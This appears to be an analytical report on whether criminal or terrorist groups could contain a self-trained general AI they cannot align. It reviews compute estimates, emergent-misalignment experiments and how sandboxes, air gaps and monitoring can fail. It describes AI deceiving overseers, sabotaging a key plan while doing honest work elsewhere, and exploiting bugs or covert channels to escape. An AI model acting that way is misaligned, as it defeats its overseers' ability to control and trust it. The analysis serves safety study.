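# Containment in place of alignment: whether small malicious groups could keep control of general AI they train themselves

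## The question and the groups it concerns

Containment and alignment are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) from doing things its developers do not want. Alignment means making the AI try to do what its developers want. Containment, called boxing in older writing, means limiting what the AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals. Researchers who study either usually have in mind a large, lawful developer that can work on both at once.

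Suppose instead that the developer is a criminal gang, a terrorist organisation or a few people who want mass death, and that the group has trained a capable general AI on its own machines. It does not know how to give the system the goals it wants, and it cannot openly ask anyone who might know. It therefore tries to contain the system by isolating it, monitoring it and restricting its permissions, and hopes to get useful work out of it anyway. The question is whether the group could stay in control that way, and whether the limits would still hold once it used the system for attacks or crime.

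In this report, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task a person can, including long projects without help. A self-trained system is one that the group trains itself, so no outside company can monitor, restrict or switch it off. The operators are the members of the group who run the system and decide what it may do.

Containment comes in four main forms. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. An air gap means a computer has no network connection to the outside world. Monitoring means people or software watch what the AI does so they can stop it in time. Narrow deployment means using a general system for only a few defined tasks, with few permissions.

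All four are supposed to prevent loss of control, a state in which the developers can no longer stop or correct the system. Developers who intend to harm other people can lose control too. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares such an accident to Chernobyl, where nobody wanted a runaway reaction and people knew how to control one, but the staff had not followed the practices that would have prevented it.

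### Why anyone expects small groups to train AGI

The best-known AI systems today are large language models (LLMs), which companies train on enormous amounts of text in data centres. If this remains the only way to build AGI, a gang cannot afford to do it. The view that small groups could build AGI depends mostly on a different kind of AI, which is so far hypothetical. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies brain algorithms, argues for this view at length in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

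Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He argues that it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, repeated across some 100 million similar units and starting from random settings. The design has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that a compact and very general learning method exists, though nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this method and will never reach AGI by growing larger. He calls a system that has it "brain-like AGI". Such a system would need algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's, whether researchers copy or reinvent them, but it would not need to simulate neurons.

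The hardware estimate comes from Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts about one arithmetic operation per signal, so he considers 10¹⁴ per second a generous upper limit. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. He therefore gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run AGI at human level and human speed about three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient.

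Training an LLM takes much more computing than running one. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that training takes perhaps several hundred million times the computing of running the model for a year. He doubts that the gap would be so wide for a brain-like method, since a human brain can become a competent engineer's in twenty years, which takes only about twenty times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. If the brain's ratio holds for AGI, anyone with enough computing to run one has nearly enough to train one.

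By 2025, Byrnes's guess for training from scratch was "one consumer gaming GPU" (graphics processing unit). A footnote in *Foom & Doom 1* adds that training on a single GPU might take many months, even if the machine learns a hundred times faster than a child. Byrnes instead expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are still cheap by industry standards, and he thinks governments could hardly track them.

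He writes that once someone has found and developed the method, probably tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train such a system. He offers no count to support this figure, which depends entirely on the hardware guess.

He also expects the method to go quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of extra research, so a group might not have a merely human-level system for long. Without a conceptual breakthrough, he expects such an AI to be badly misaligned whoever built it. On this view, developers who can train the system normally can't align it, and the gang differs from a university laboratory only in what it does after training.

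### Objections

Byrnes calls the GPU figure a guess, and his own corrections show how uncertain it is. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, he said he felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. That is well above the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the gaming PC, but he kept his headline odds. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports in the 2023 essay, thinks training would take around 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than speed.

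A longer reply, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), reaches a similar figure by a different argument, concluding that training an AGI probably needs at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. People seem to learn from far less data than machines do, and the essay attributes most of the difference to prior experience and brain size rather than to a much better algorithm that is still undiscovered. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades learning how the world looks and moves. The brain is also perhaps fifteen times the rumoured size of one of the biggest current models, if one synapse counts as one adjustable number. The known techniques that would close the remaining gap mostly require more computing per example.

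Byrnes replied in the comments that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He added that his hardware estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does, and only slightly on how little data it needs. That is a fair reply, and it means the 2026 essay removes only a minor support for his estimate. But the reply adds no evidence for the main support, the amount of computing the brain does. If the critics are right about needing a thousand GPUs, five people with savings probably could not afford them, but a criminal business with a few million dollars might.

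In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that any new method will first work in an inefficient version on a huge cluster. He expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to exist more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If he is right, big developers will already have AGI by the time small groups can build it. That would give everyone else some time to prepare, but it would not stop the small groups from building it.

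The history of the field also suggests that scale is an advantage. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019 holds that general methods that exploit computing power win in the long run. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading, on which scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, on which methods built on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods built on computation. Only the hard reading conflicts with Byrnes, since a cortex-like learner would itself be a general method. The record of efficiency gains is harder to reconcile with his view. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements to LLM training helped more at larger amounts of computing. For example, the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were short of high-end chips and had strong reason to economise,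 but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that their most helpful innovations work best at scale.

Nobody has found the necessary algorithm, despite decades of work on the cortex. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, and he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He argues in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* that chips are not what holds small companies back. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime's worth of computing cost roughly $200,000 and expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later.

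People are still looking for a new paradigm. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training greatly oversized networks at very high learning rates on small, carefully filtered datasets, in the hope of getting human-like efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* warns against assuming that a new paradigm must be remote, because the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, dates only from 2017. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows. With a range that wide, the possibility deserves study, but nobody should plan around a particular date.

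### How far small groups stand from the frontier

Small groups are a very long way from being able to train general AI by the known route. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026 that put the most expensive single training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. The final run is also the smaller part of the total cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs behind released models. Developers must also pay staff. In a 2024 Epoch AI study, researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

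Groups that follow earlier developers spend less because they can skip much of the experimentation. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At a typical rental price of around $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $8.5 million, if nothing went wrong and the group already knew exactly what to do. On ten GPUs, the same run would take over thirty years.

One person can now train a system like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for less than $100. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes cites Andrej Karpathy's figures of about $43,000 for the original run and $73 for a present-day equivalent, which takes three hours on eight rented H100s. Cheaper hardware explains part of this 600-fold drop over seven years. Much of the rest comes from what Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as software progress, meaning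 better algorithms or data that reach the same capability with less training compute. GPT-2 is nowhere near AGI, however, and frontier models have also advanced since 2019.

A small group in late 2026 can train toy models, and a rich one could conceivably pay for a single training run of a kind that was impressive a couple of years ago. Neither can train AGI unless the training method changes, but either could adapt a leaked one. Byrnes predicts in the 2023 essay that the finished parameters of any AGI will reach the dark web sooner or later, and that adapting them will take far less computing than training did. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is sceptical about cheap training but allows that a finished AGI might run on a consumer graphics card. A group that adapted a leaked system would also have no company monitoring it, and most of what applies to a self-trained system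 would apply to the leaked one.

### What makes a group under-resourced

An under-resourced group has few people, little money, no alignment researchers and a need for secrecy. Each shortage makes the others worse. With few people, whoever watches the AI also has to maintain the machines and carry on the group's business. With little money, the group cannot build a second system just to see how the first might fail. A competent engineer can learn to train a model from a published recipe, but in Byrnes's view no recipe exists for aligning a brain-like AGI.

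The need for secrecy is the main difference between a malicious group and one that is merely small. A start-up with five employees and little money can still hire a security consultant for a day, publish a puzzling result and ask for comments, or call the police after a break-in. A gang cannot do any of these things without exposing itself. Money only partly solves this problem, because the gang can buy help only from criminals or people willing to deal with them.

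In 2016, Yampolskiy listed who was likely to build dangerous AI on purpose, as described in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. The list included well-resourced militaries, governments and corporations, but also hackers, doomsday cults and criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame for them. He considered deliberate malice the most dangerous origin of such AI, partly because a malicious design is just as likely as any other to contain ordinary engineering mistakes.

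### Three example groups

Three invented groups will serve as tests. Their sizes and budgets are stipulations.

The fraud ring has a steady income and about thirty members, several of whom are good programmers. It works online every day, deceiving strangers and moving money, and it would want its AI to do the same work at greater volume. A system cut off from the network would be of little use to the ring for most of the day.

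The armed group has a political aim and several hundred members, three or four of whom could run such a system. It attacks a few times a year and spends the rest of its time planning, recruiting and hiding, so its AI could be useful even if it were kept in a closed room for months. The group expects to still exist in ten years.

The omnicidal cell is five people, one of them a gifted engineer, who want to kill all or nearly all of humanity. They live on savings, trust no outsiders and need their AI for a single project. They have no customers or supporters, and no future to protect if the project succeeds, which may change how much they care about keeping control of the AI.

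Nobody has documented a group of any of these kinds training its own general AI, let alone trying to contain one, so the evidence is indirect. It includes arguments about what containment can do in principle and cases where large AI laboratories failed to contain their own systems. A problem that defeats a well-staffed laboratory would probably defeat a small group too, but a laboratory's success is much weaker evidence that a small group would succeed. Experiments on persuasion and training bear on how a confined system might behave and how its keepers might respond. The history of violent and criminal groups shows how they have treated dangerous tools, though none of those tools could form plans.

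## What alignment provides that containment does not

### Controlling what a system can do and shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction between containment and alignment its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a developer's problem with an AI resembles an old problem in economics, how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interest. He sorts the possible solutions into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be", in the words of *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the book. Motivation selection tries to ensure that the AI wants things its developers find acceptable.

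*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists several methods of capability control. Boxing reduces contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some threshold. Incentive methods don't change the AI's goals, but arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is the best way to reach those goals. Sandboxes and air gaps are forms of boxing, narrow deployment combines boxing with some stunting, and monitoring works much like tripwires.

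Motivation selection includes writing goals directly into the system. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, adds two less direct methods. Developers can specify a way for the AI to work out what people value, or they can start with a creature whose motives are already decent and make it more intelligent. Bostrom asks which set of methods suits the situation rather than which single method is best, so he expects developers to combine them.

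Large developers also plan to combine alignment with containment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence at Google DeepMind. The first is training meant to align the model. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access control to limit the damage if the training has failed. A gang that relies on containment has only the second. The paper defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes, which excludes a gang that is its own developer. Its definition of misalignment does apply to the gang's AI, because an AI that knowingly works against its developer's intent is misaligned even if the developer intends murder.

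### The argument against substitution

The case against using containment in place of alignment has three premises: operators can use a system for a purpose only if they get it to work for that purpose, a system with other goals does not reliably do that work, and containment limits the harm a system can do without changing its goals. If all three hold, a group that has only containment may be safe from its AI but cannot count on the AI's help.

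Critics have questioned the premise about containment. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought it gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Even if the operators can always do that, switching the system off ends the work as well as the danger, so a group that has to do it often gets little use from the system. The writer Kevin Kelly expected people simply to reprogram an AI whose decisions they regretted. Reprogramming would help, but it changes the system's goals, so it is alignment done late. It also requires the operators to notice the bad decisions and know what to change.

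The argument rests mainly on the claim that an unaligned system does not work reliably for its operators. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends a version of this claim for AGI that surpasses people in practically every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, and an aligned one might help its owners do so. For the owners to succeed, the system must act on their intentions repeatedly over a long plan. According to the paper, catastrophic misuse without any alignment "seems extremely hard, perhaps in many cases practically impossible", because alignment techniques are what make AI behaviour predictable and useful.

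They qualify this by saying that alignment comes in degrees, and that the degree misuse requires depends on the context. A partly aligned system might be unsafe to own but still carry out a single harmful act, which could be catastrophic if the system is powerful enough. They also distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match the group's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the goals still match after the group changes its mind. With only static alignment, a plan with many steps may fail partway through.

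Over ten years the armed group will change its leaders, its targets and perhaps its cause, so it needs dynamic alignment, which can follow those changes. The omnicidal cell has one fixed aim and needs cooperation only once, so partial and temporary alignment might be enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the whole matter "necessarily speculative", and their argument covers only deliberate misuse, not the enormous harm an unaligned system could still do without anyone planning it.

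### The captive expert

Captors can get useful work from a prisoner who shares none of their goals if they can check the result. Suppose a gang kidnaps a locksmith and orders him to open a safe. He would ruin the job if he could, but the gang can see whether the door opens. Now suppose the gang kidnaps an engineer and has her design a tunnel that must hold on the one night they will use it. Nobody in the gang can read the drawings, so if she has put in a weak beam, they won't find out until the tunnel collapses on them.

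An unaligned worker can still be very useful wherever checking the result is much easier than producing it. *Superintelligence 13* warns that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence and do not let anyone use it fully. But it adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its owners' goals if people deal with it in the right way. *Superintelligence 13* cites a scheme by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for getting an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problems safely.

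A gang can control a kidnapped locksmith with threats because it knows he wants to live and go home. Operators who have failed to align their AI may not know what it wants. Bostrom's incentive methods are meant to get around this by designing rewards that the AI cannot give itself, perhaps protected by cryptography, or by making the AI care so little about the future that a long plot does not justify the risk of detection. But these methods need some alignment to work, because somebody must already have shaped the AI's motives so that it reliably cares about a particular reward or cares little about the future.

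The other difference is that a contained but unaligned AI can be skilled at hiding its mistakes. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the AI knows they are wrong. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that an unaligned AI asked to do alignment research would at best care about impressing people, and people are often impressed by incorrect alignment ideas. A gang with a contained system and no alignment researchers might well be tempted to ask the system how to align it. That would be an especially bad question to ask, because nobody in the gang could check the answer.

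### Quick results and plans with one attempt

The fraud ring is in roughly the same position as the locksmith's captors. It gives its AI thousands of small jobs and learns within hours or days whether each stranger has paid. If the system spoils one job in twenty, the ring loses about 5% of its takings and can probably see that something is wrong. It can also discard whatever works badly and try again the next day. For this kind of work, checking results could make up for a good deal of missing alignment, but the ring can get those results only by connecting the system to the outside world.

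However, the ring can see at once only whether the money has arrived. It may not learn for months whether the AI kept some of the money, left a trail for the police or used its contact with strangers for some purpose of its own. Researchers call a related failure specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure its developers chose but not what they meant by it. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so as not to lose. If a ring measures success by money received, its AI may get the money in a way that sends the ring's members to prison.

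An armed group that gets a plan of attack from its AI learns whether the plan was sound only when it succeeds or fails. The group can check some of the AI's other work, such as accounts, translations and summaries of documents that a member has read. It could also divide a plan into pieces and have someone examine each one. That would catch incompetence and crude sabotage, but could easily miss a flaw in how the pieces fit together.

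Spot checks do little for long projects, as Byrnes explains. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. Every decision rests on what the AI learned along the way, so a supervisor who looks at one decision cannot tell whether it is good. Checking 0.1% of the output is hardly easier than redoing the whole project. Byrnes is writing about weaker AIs that supervise stronger ones, but the point applies at least as well to three or four people with other duties. A hostile system would also have no reason to spread its sabotage evenly, and could do honest work all year while sabotaging only the plan that mattered.

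Of the groups considered, the omnicidal cell is the least able to check its AI's work. Its single project has no precedent and allows no second attempt, and five people are unlikely to have the knowledge to judge each part. The cell may need its AI's cooperation only briefly, but it has almost no way to tell whether the AI is cooperating.

### Why good work under confinement proves little

If a contained system has worked well for six months, its operators will be inclined to trust it, but Bostrom warns developers not to rely on observed behaviour in this way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a simplified picture that divides a model's behaviour into good behaviour that will last, good behaviour that will turn into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and behaviour that is plainly bad or incoherent. Training that rewards good behaviour removes most of the third kind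 but does not change the ratio between the first two, because they look the same.

The same point follows from Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. After an observation, the odds that a system is loyal equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the observation if the system is loyal, divided by its probability if the system is not. If a loyal system would get through six months without incident 99% of the time, and so would a disloyal one that knows it cannot get out, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however long the good conduct lasts.

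A clean record after six months in containment makes it less likely that the AI is clumsy, openly hostile or unable to tell when people are watching, but a small group could have caught such a system anyway. The group mainly wants to know what the AI would do with more freedom, and the record provides little evidence about that.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning as it works, which would raise a further problem. Even if it has good intentions at one moment, he writes, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". Its abilities would change too. He points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards.

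Byrnes accepts that the apparent niceness of today's language models is some evidence that they really are nice, because they learned from human writing, where kindness is usually not a cover for a plot. How strongly a record of good behaviour counts as evidence therefore depends on how the developers made the system.

### Copying published training methods

A group with no alignment researchers can still read the methods that companies and universities have published for turning a raw language model into an obedient assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training moves the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI uses a language model instead of people to judge the answers. Representation engineering directly alters a model's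 internal activity, for example to make the model more or less honest. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which a group has if it runs its own copy.

None of these alignment methods requires the developer to be decent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers as the most straightforward case, since designers can apply the methods at will. They also note that Bai and colleagues, who introduced constitutional AI in 2022, acknowledged that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Containment would then not have to replace alignment, because the group could download a serviceable amount of alignment.

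For language models this objection is strong, for reasons Byrnes himself gives in *Foom & Doom 2*. A language model picks up human patterns of behaviour, including cooperation, by learning to predict human text, and later training mostly selects among those patterns. Byrnes illustrates this with invented figures for the chance that a model proves a difficult theorem, which rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training to 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after RLHF and 30% after further training on problems with checkable answers. Learning from text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by another 300. RLHF also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A gang that got hold of a leaked language model would therefore start with a mostly cooperative one.

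Byrnes expects none of this to carry over to brain-like AGI. Such a system would learn about people as a hunter learns about deer, without automatically imitating them. Its goals would all come from its reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing. He predicts that the source code will have a slot for this function and claims that nobody knows what to write there to stop the AI from trying to kill everyone.

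He considers whether developers could fill the space with a model trained on human ratings, as in RLHF. He thinks RLHF works because developers push the language model only gently towards high scores. If they push too hard, the model finds absurd outputs that score well, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over, and becomes less capable. A brain-like AGI would become capable only if developers pushed it hard, so the same flaws in the ratings would produce a powerful agent with strange goals. Developers also cannot use the ratings to distinguish between an AI that has learned not to do bad things and one that has learned not to get caught. A gang that rewarded every sign of obedience would have the same problem.

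The argument is theoretical, and Byrnes does not claim the problem is unsolvable. He thinks the human genome gives people compassion and respect for norms through the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code is.

If somebody solved the alignment problem and published the solution, a malicious group could copy it, but it might not suit the group's aims. An AI with something like human compassion would be little help in harming people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would largely succeed. A method for making AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, would suit the group better. The same two philosophers observe that people can also repurpose a corrigible system for any end they like. Whether copying would help the group depends partly on which kind of solution comes first.

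### What training for crime might do to the system

A group that started from a leaked language model would probably want to fine-tune it, or train it further, for its own purposes. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this could change the model's behavior more than the group intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

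*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct answers and two kinds of incorrect answers. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers, then tested them on 44 prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted responses that showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ways to make money quickly.

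The effect appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though the code dataset had to be three quarters insecure. It also appeared when the team rewarded o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, for inaccurate answers. It does not require a very large model either. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent.

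Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters in the model's training text. They found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a villainous character the model has already learned, so the model also shows that character's other behaviors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in a model's activity throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0.0%, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%.

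Other results are less alarming. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on narrowly harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

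None of these experiments trained a model to defraud strangers for its operators' benefit, so applying the results to a gang is partly guesswork. The nearest comparison is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, however harmful. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general malice. Training a model to obey bad people may therefore change it less than training it to betray the person it is talking to, as insecure code and bad medical advice both do. If so, the fraud ring has more to fear than the armed group, because the ring's AI would mostly talk to people in order to harm them, while the armed group's would mostly draft things for members.

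Misalignment may be reversible. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps (140 examples, though the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

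Later papers disagree about how easy the repair is. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the model quickly moved back towards its original behaviour, however long the harmful training had lasted, but that safety training was undone in the same way. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found almost immediate recovery too, then traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once length was corrected for, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

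Two other repairs only partly worked. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), retraining an ability reduced the misalignment caused by two harmful datasets that had weakened it, but not the misalignment caused by bad medical advice, which had not weakened it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

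Any group that can fine-tune a model can also carry out a repair that takes a few hundred examples. But a fraud ring that needs its model to commit fraud has to keep training it on fraud, so it might have to repeat the repair after every round. It would also have to notice that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues trained one model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

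All of this concerns language models. If emergent misalignment comes from characters in human text, a brain-like AGI that never learned by imitating such text might not develop it, but that AGI would also lack the helpful characters that make the misalignment so quick to repair in language models.

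## What sandboxes, air gaps, monitoring and narrow deployment demand of a small team

Computer scientists were trying to contain programs long before people worried about containing AI. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer gives private data to somebody else's program, such as one that calculates taxes, and wants to be sure the program does not pass the data on. Lampson pointed out that even with files, messages and other obvious routes blocked, a program can still leak data through "covert channels", which are things nobody intended as a means of communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine.

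Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the problem to AI in 2012. Unlike Lampson's program, which was fixed code that someone might have rigged in advance, an AI could study its confinement and look for a way out. According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), Yampolskiy suggested limiting such an AI to yes-or-no answers and thought nobody should release it "regardless of circumstances".

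Four years later, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) conceded in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the existing proposals seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". They call containment light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the AI or its developers, and heavy if it severely limits the AI's usefulness. An off switch within reach counts as light, while restricting the AI to answering multiple-choice questions counts as heavy. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself.

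Their container is for testing an AGI, so that researchers can learn what it is like before they use it. A malicious group would want its container to hold while the AI works, perhaps for years. The group may have no competitors to race, so it can work slowly, but it can't take on many people.

### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operators list the files and connections a program may use, and the operating system blocks everything else. A virtual machine gives the program a whole simulated computer of its own. The software is free or nearly so, and one competent engineer can probably set it up in days. It is good at preventing accidents, such as an AI deleting files outside its own area.

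The operators have to assume that the software enforcing the list contains no flaw the AI can find. Babcock and colleagues found from public records of software vulnerabilities that people were still discovering holes in established sandboxes and virtual machines. GPUs, which a self-trained system would almost certainly run on, made things worse because they share memory with the host computer but lack the protections built into ordinary processors. Ten years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI laboratories, still lists this as a gap. According to the draft, keeping a program's memory separate on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the ordinary processor beside the GPU.

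An AI could try to escape containment without being hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagine one whose only goal is a high score in a Super Mario game. Human players have found bugs in such games that produce scores impossible in normal play. The AI has no reason to regard using a bug as cheating, since the bug is as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. If bugs raised its score a lot, it might then try to raise it further by going outside the program that runs the game.

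The operators also need to trust what they see, and keeping the program contained doesn't guarantee that. Babcock and colleagues want a container to protect its logs, so that the logs show what the system did, and to let the operators restore the hardware to a clean state after each run. They knew of no software that met all their requirements, but they thought someone could build it, largely from existing parts.

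The main burden of a sandbox is upkeep, because the software's developers keep finding flaws and releasing fixes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how laboratories can protect their models from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) expects even the least protected laboratory to install updates within two weeks and to have somebody who follows security news. For a small group, that takes part of one skilled person's time for as long as the system exists.

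### Air gaps

An air gap is the strongest of the four measures against a system that tries to copy itself elsewhere, because it makes any flaw in the network software irrelevant. The equipment costs nothing, since the operators only have to leave the network cable unplugged.

An air gap is harder to run than to set up. Somebody has to carry data and software updates in by hand and carry the results out, which makes the sandbox inside harder to keep up to date. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections while working around a technical problem. Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that a program could in principle use to send data out. Shielding against this exists, but mostly in the military.

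RAND's strictest rules for an air gap require several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and allow no more than 50 gigabytes to leave in a month. Nobody may work with the system alone. Staff must inspect every device, for example once a week, for drill holes and swapped cables. If the system breaks down, nobody may connect an outside device to repair it, however urgent the work. A group of six could in principle adopt most of these rules, but the last will be harder to follow when the system has crashed and the only member who can fix it has a laptop at hand.

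Even a perfect air gap does nothing about the content of the results, which may be as treacherous as the kidnapped engineer's drawings.

An alternative is to leave a connection open but make it very slow. RAND describes a server that lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Some frontier models already take up a terabyte or more, and copying out one terabyte at that rate would take nearly 300 years. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind because it would still work if every other defence had failed.

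The method relies on the model being large. An AGI of 10 or 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's two guesses for an adult brain, would take about three years or about 29 years to get out. A group could tighten the limit. RAND's example is a cap of 1% of the model's size per year, which for a 10-gigabyte model is about 11 kilobytes an hour, or roughly 1,900 words of plain text. RAND also advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the model or less, which lowers the limit to about 190 words an hour. That would still be useful for some purposes. But RAND says the approach may stop working if small models become dangerous, and a slow connection only keeps the whole system from getting out. It doesn't stop short messages, which can also do harm.

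### Monitoring and the arithmetic of one chair

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and acts in time. The operators therefore rely on accurate logs, a working off switch and the harmful act taking longer than their response.

A week has 168 hours, so having one person watch the system at all times takes 4.2 people if each member works forty hours a week. If each is also away for six weeks a year through leave or illness, it takes nearly five. A group of six then has little more than one person's time left for maintaining the machines, raising money and pursuing its goals. If the group also follows RAND's rule that nobody should be alone with the system, it needs two people watching at all times, which takes between nine and ten people.

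Staffing one monitoring post around the clock would occupy almost the whole omnicidal cell. The armed group has only three or four members who could run such a system, and even four working forty-hour weeks would cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours. It could train others to keep watch and call for help, which would work for alarms that are easy to recognise. The fraud ring can spare five of its thirty members, though it might not want to use five of its programmers.

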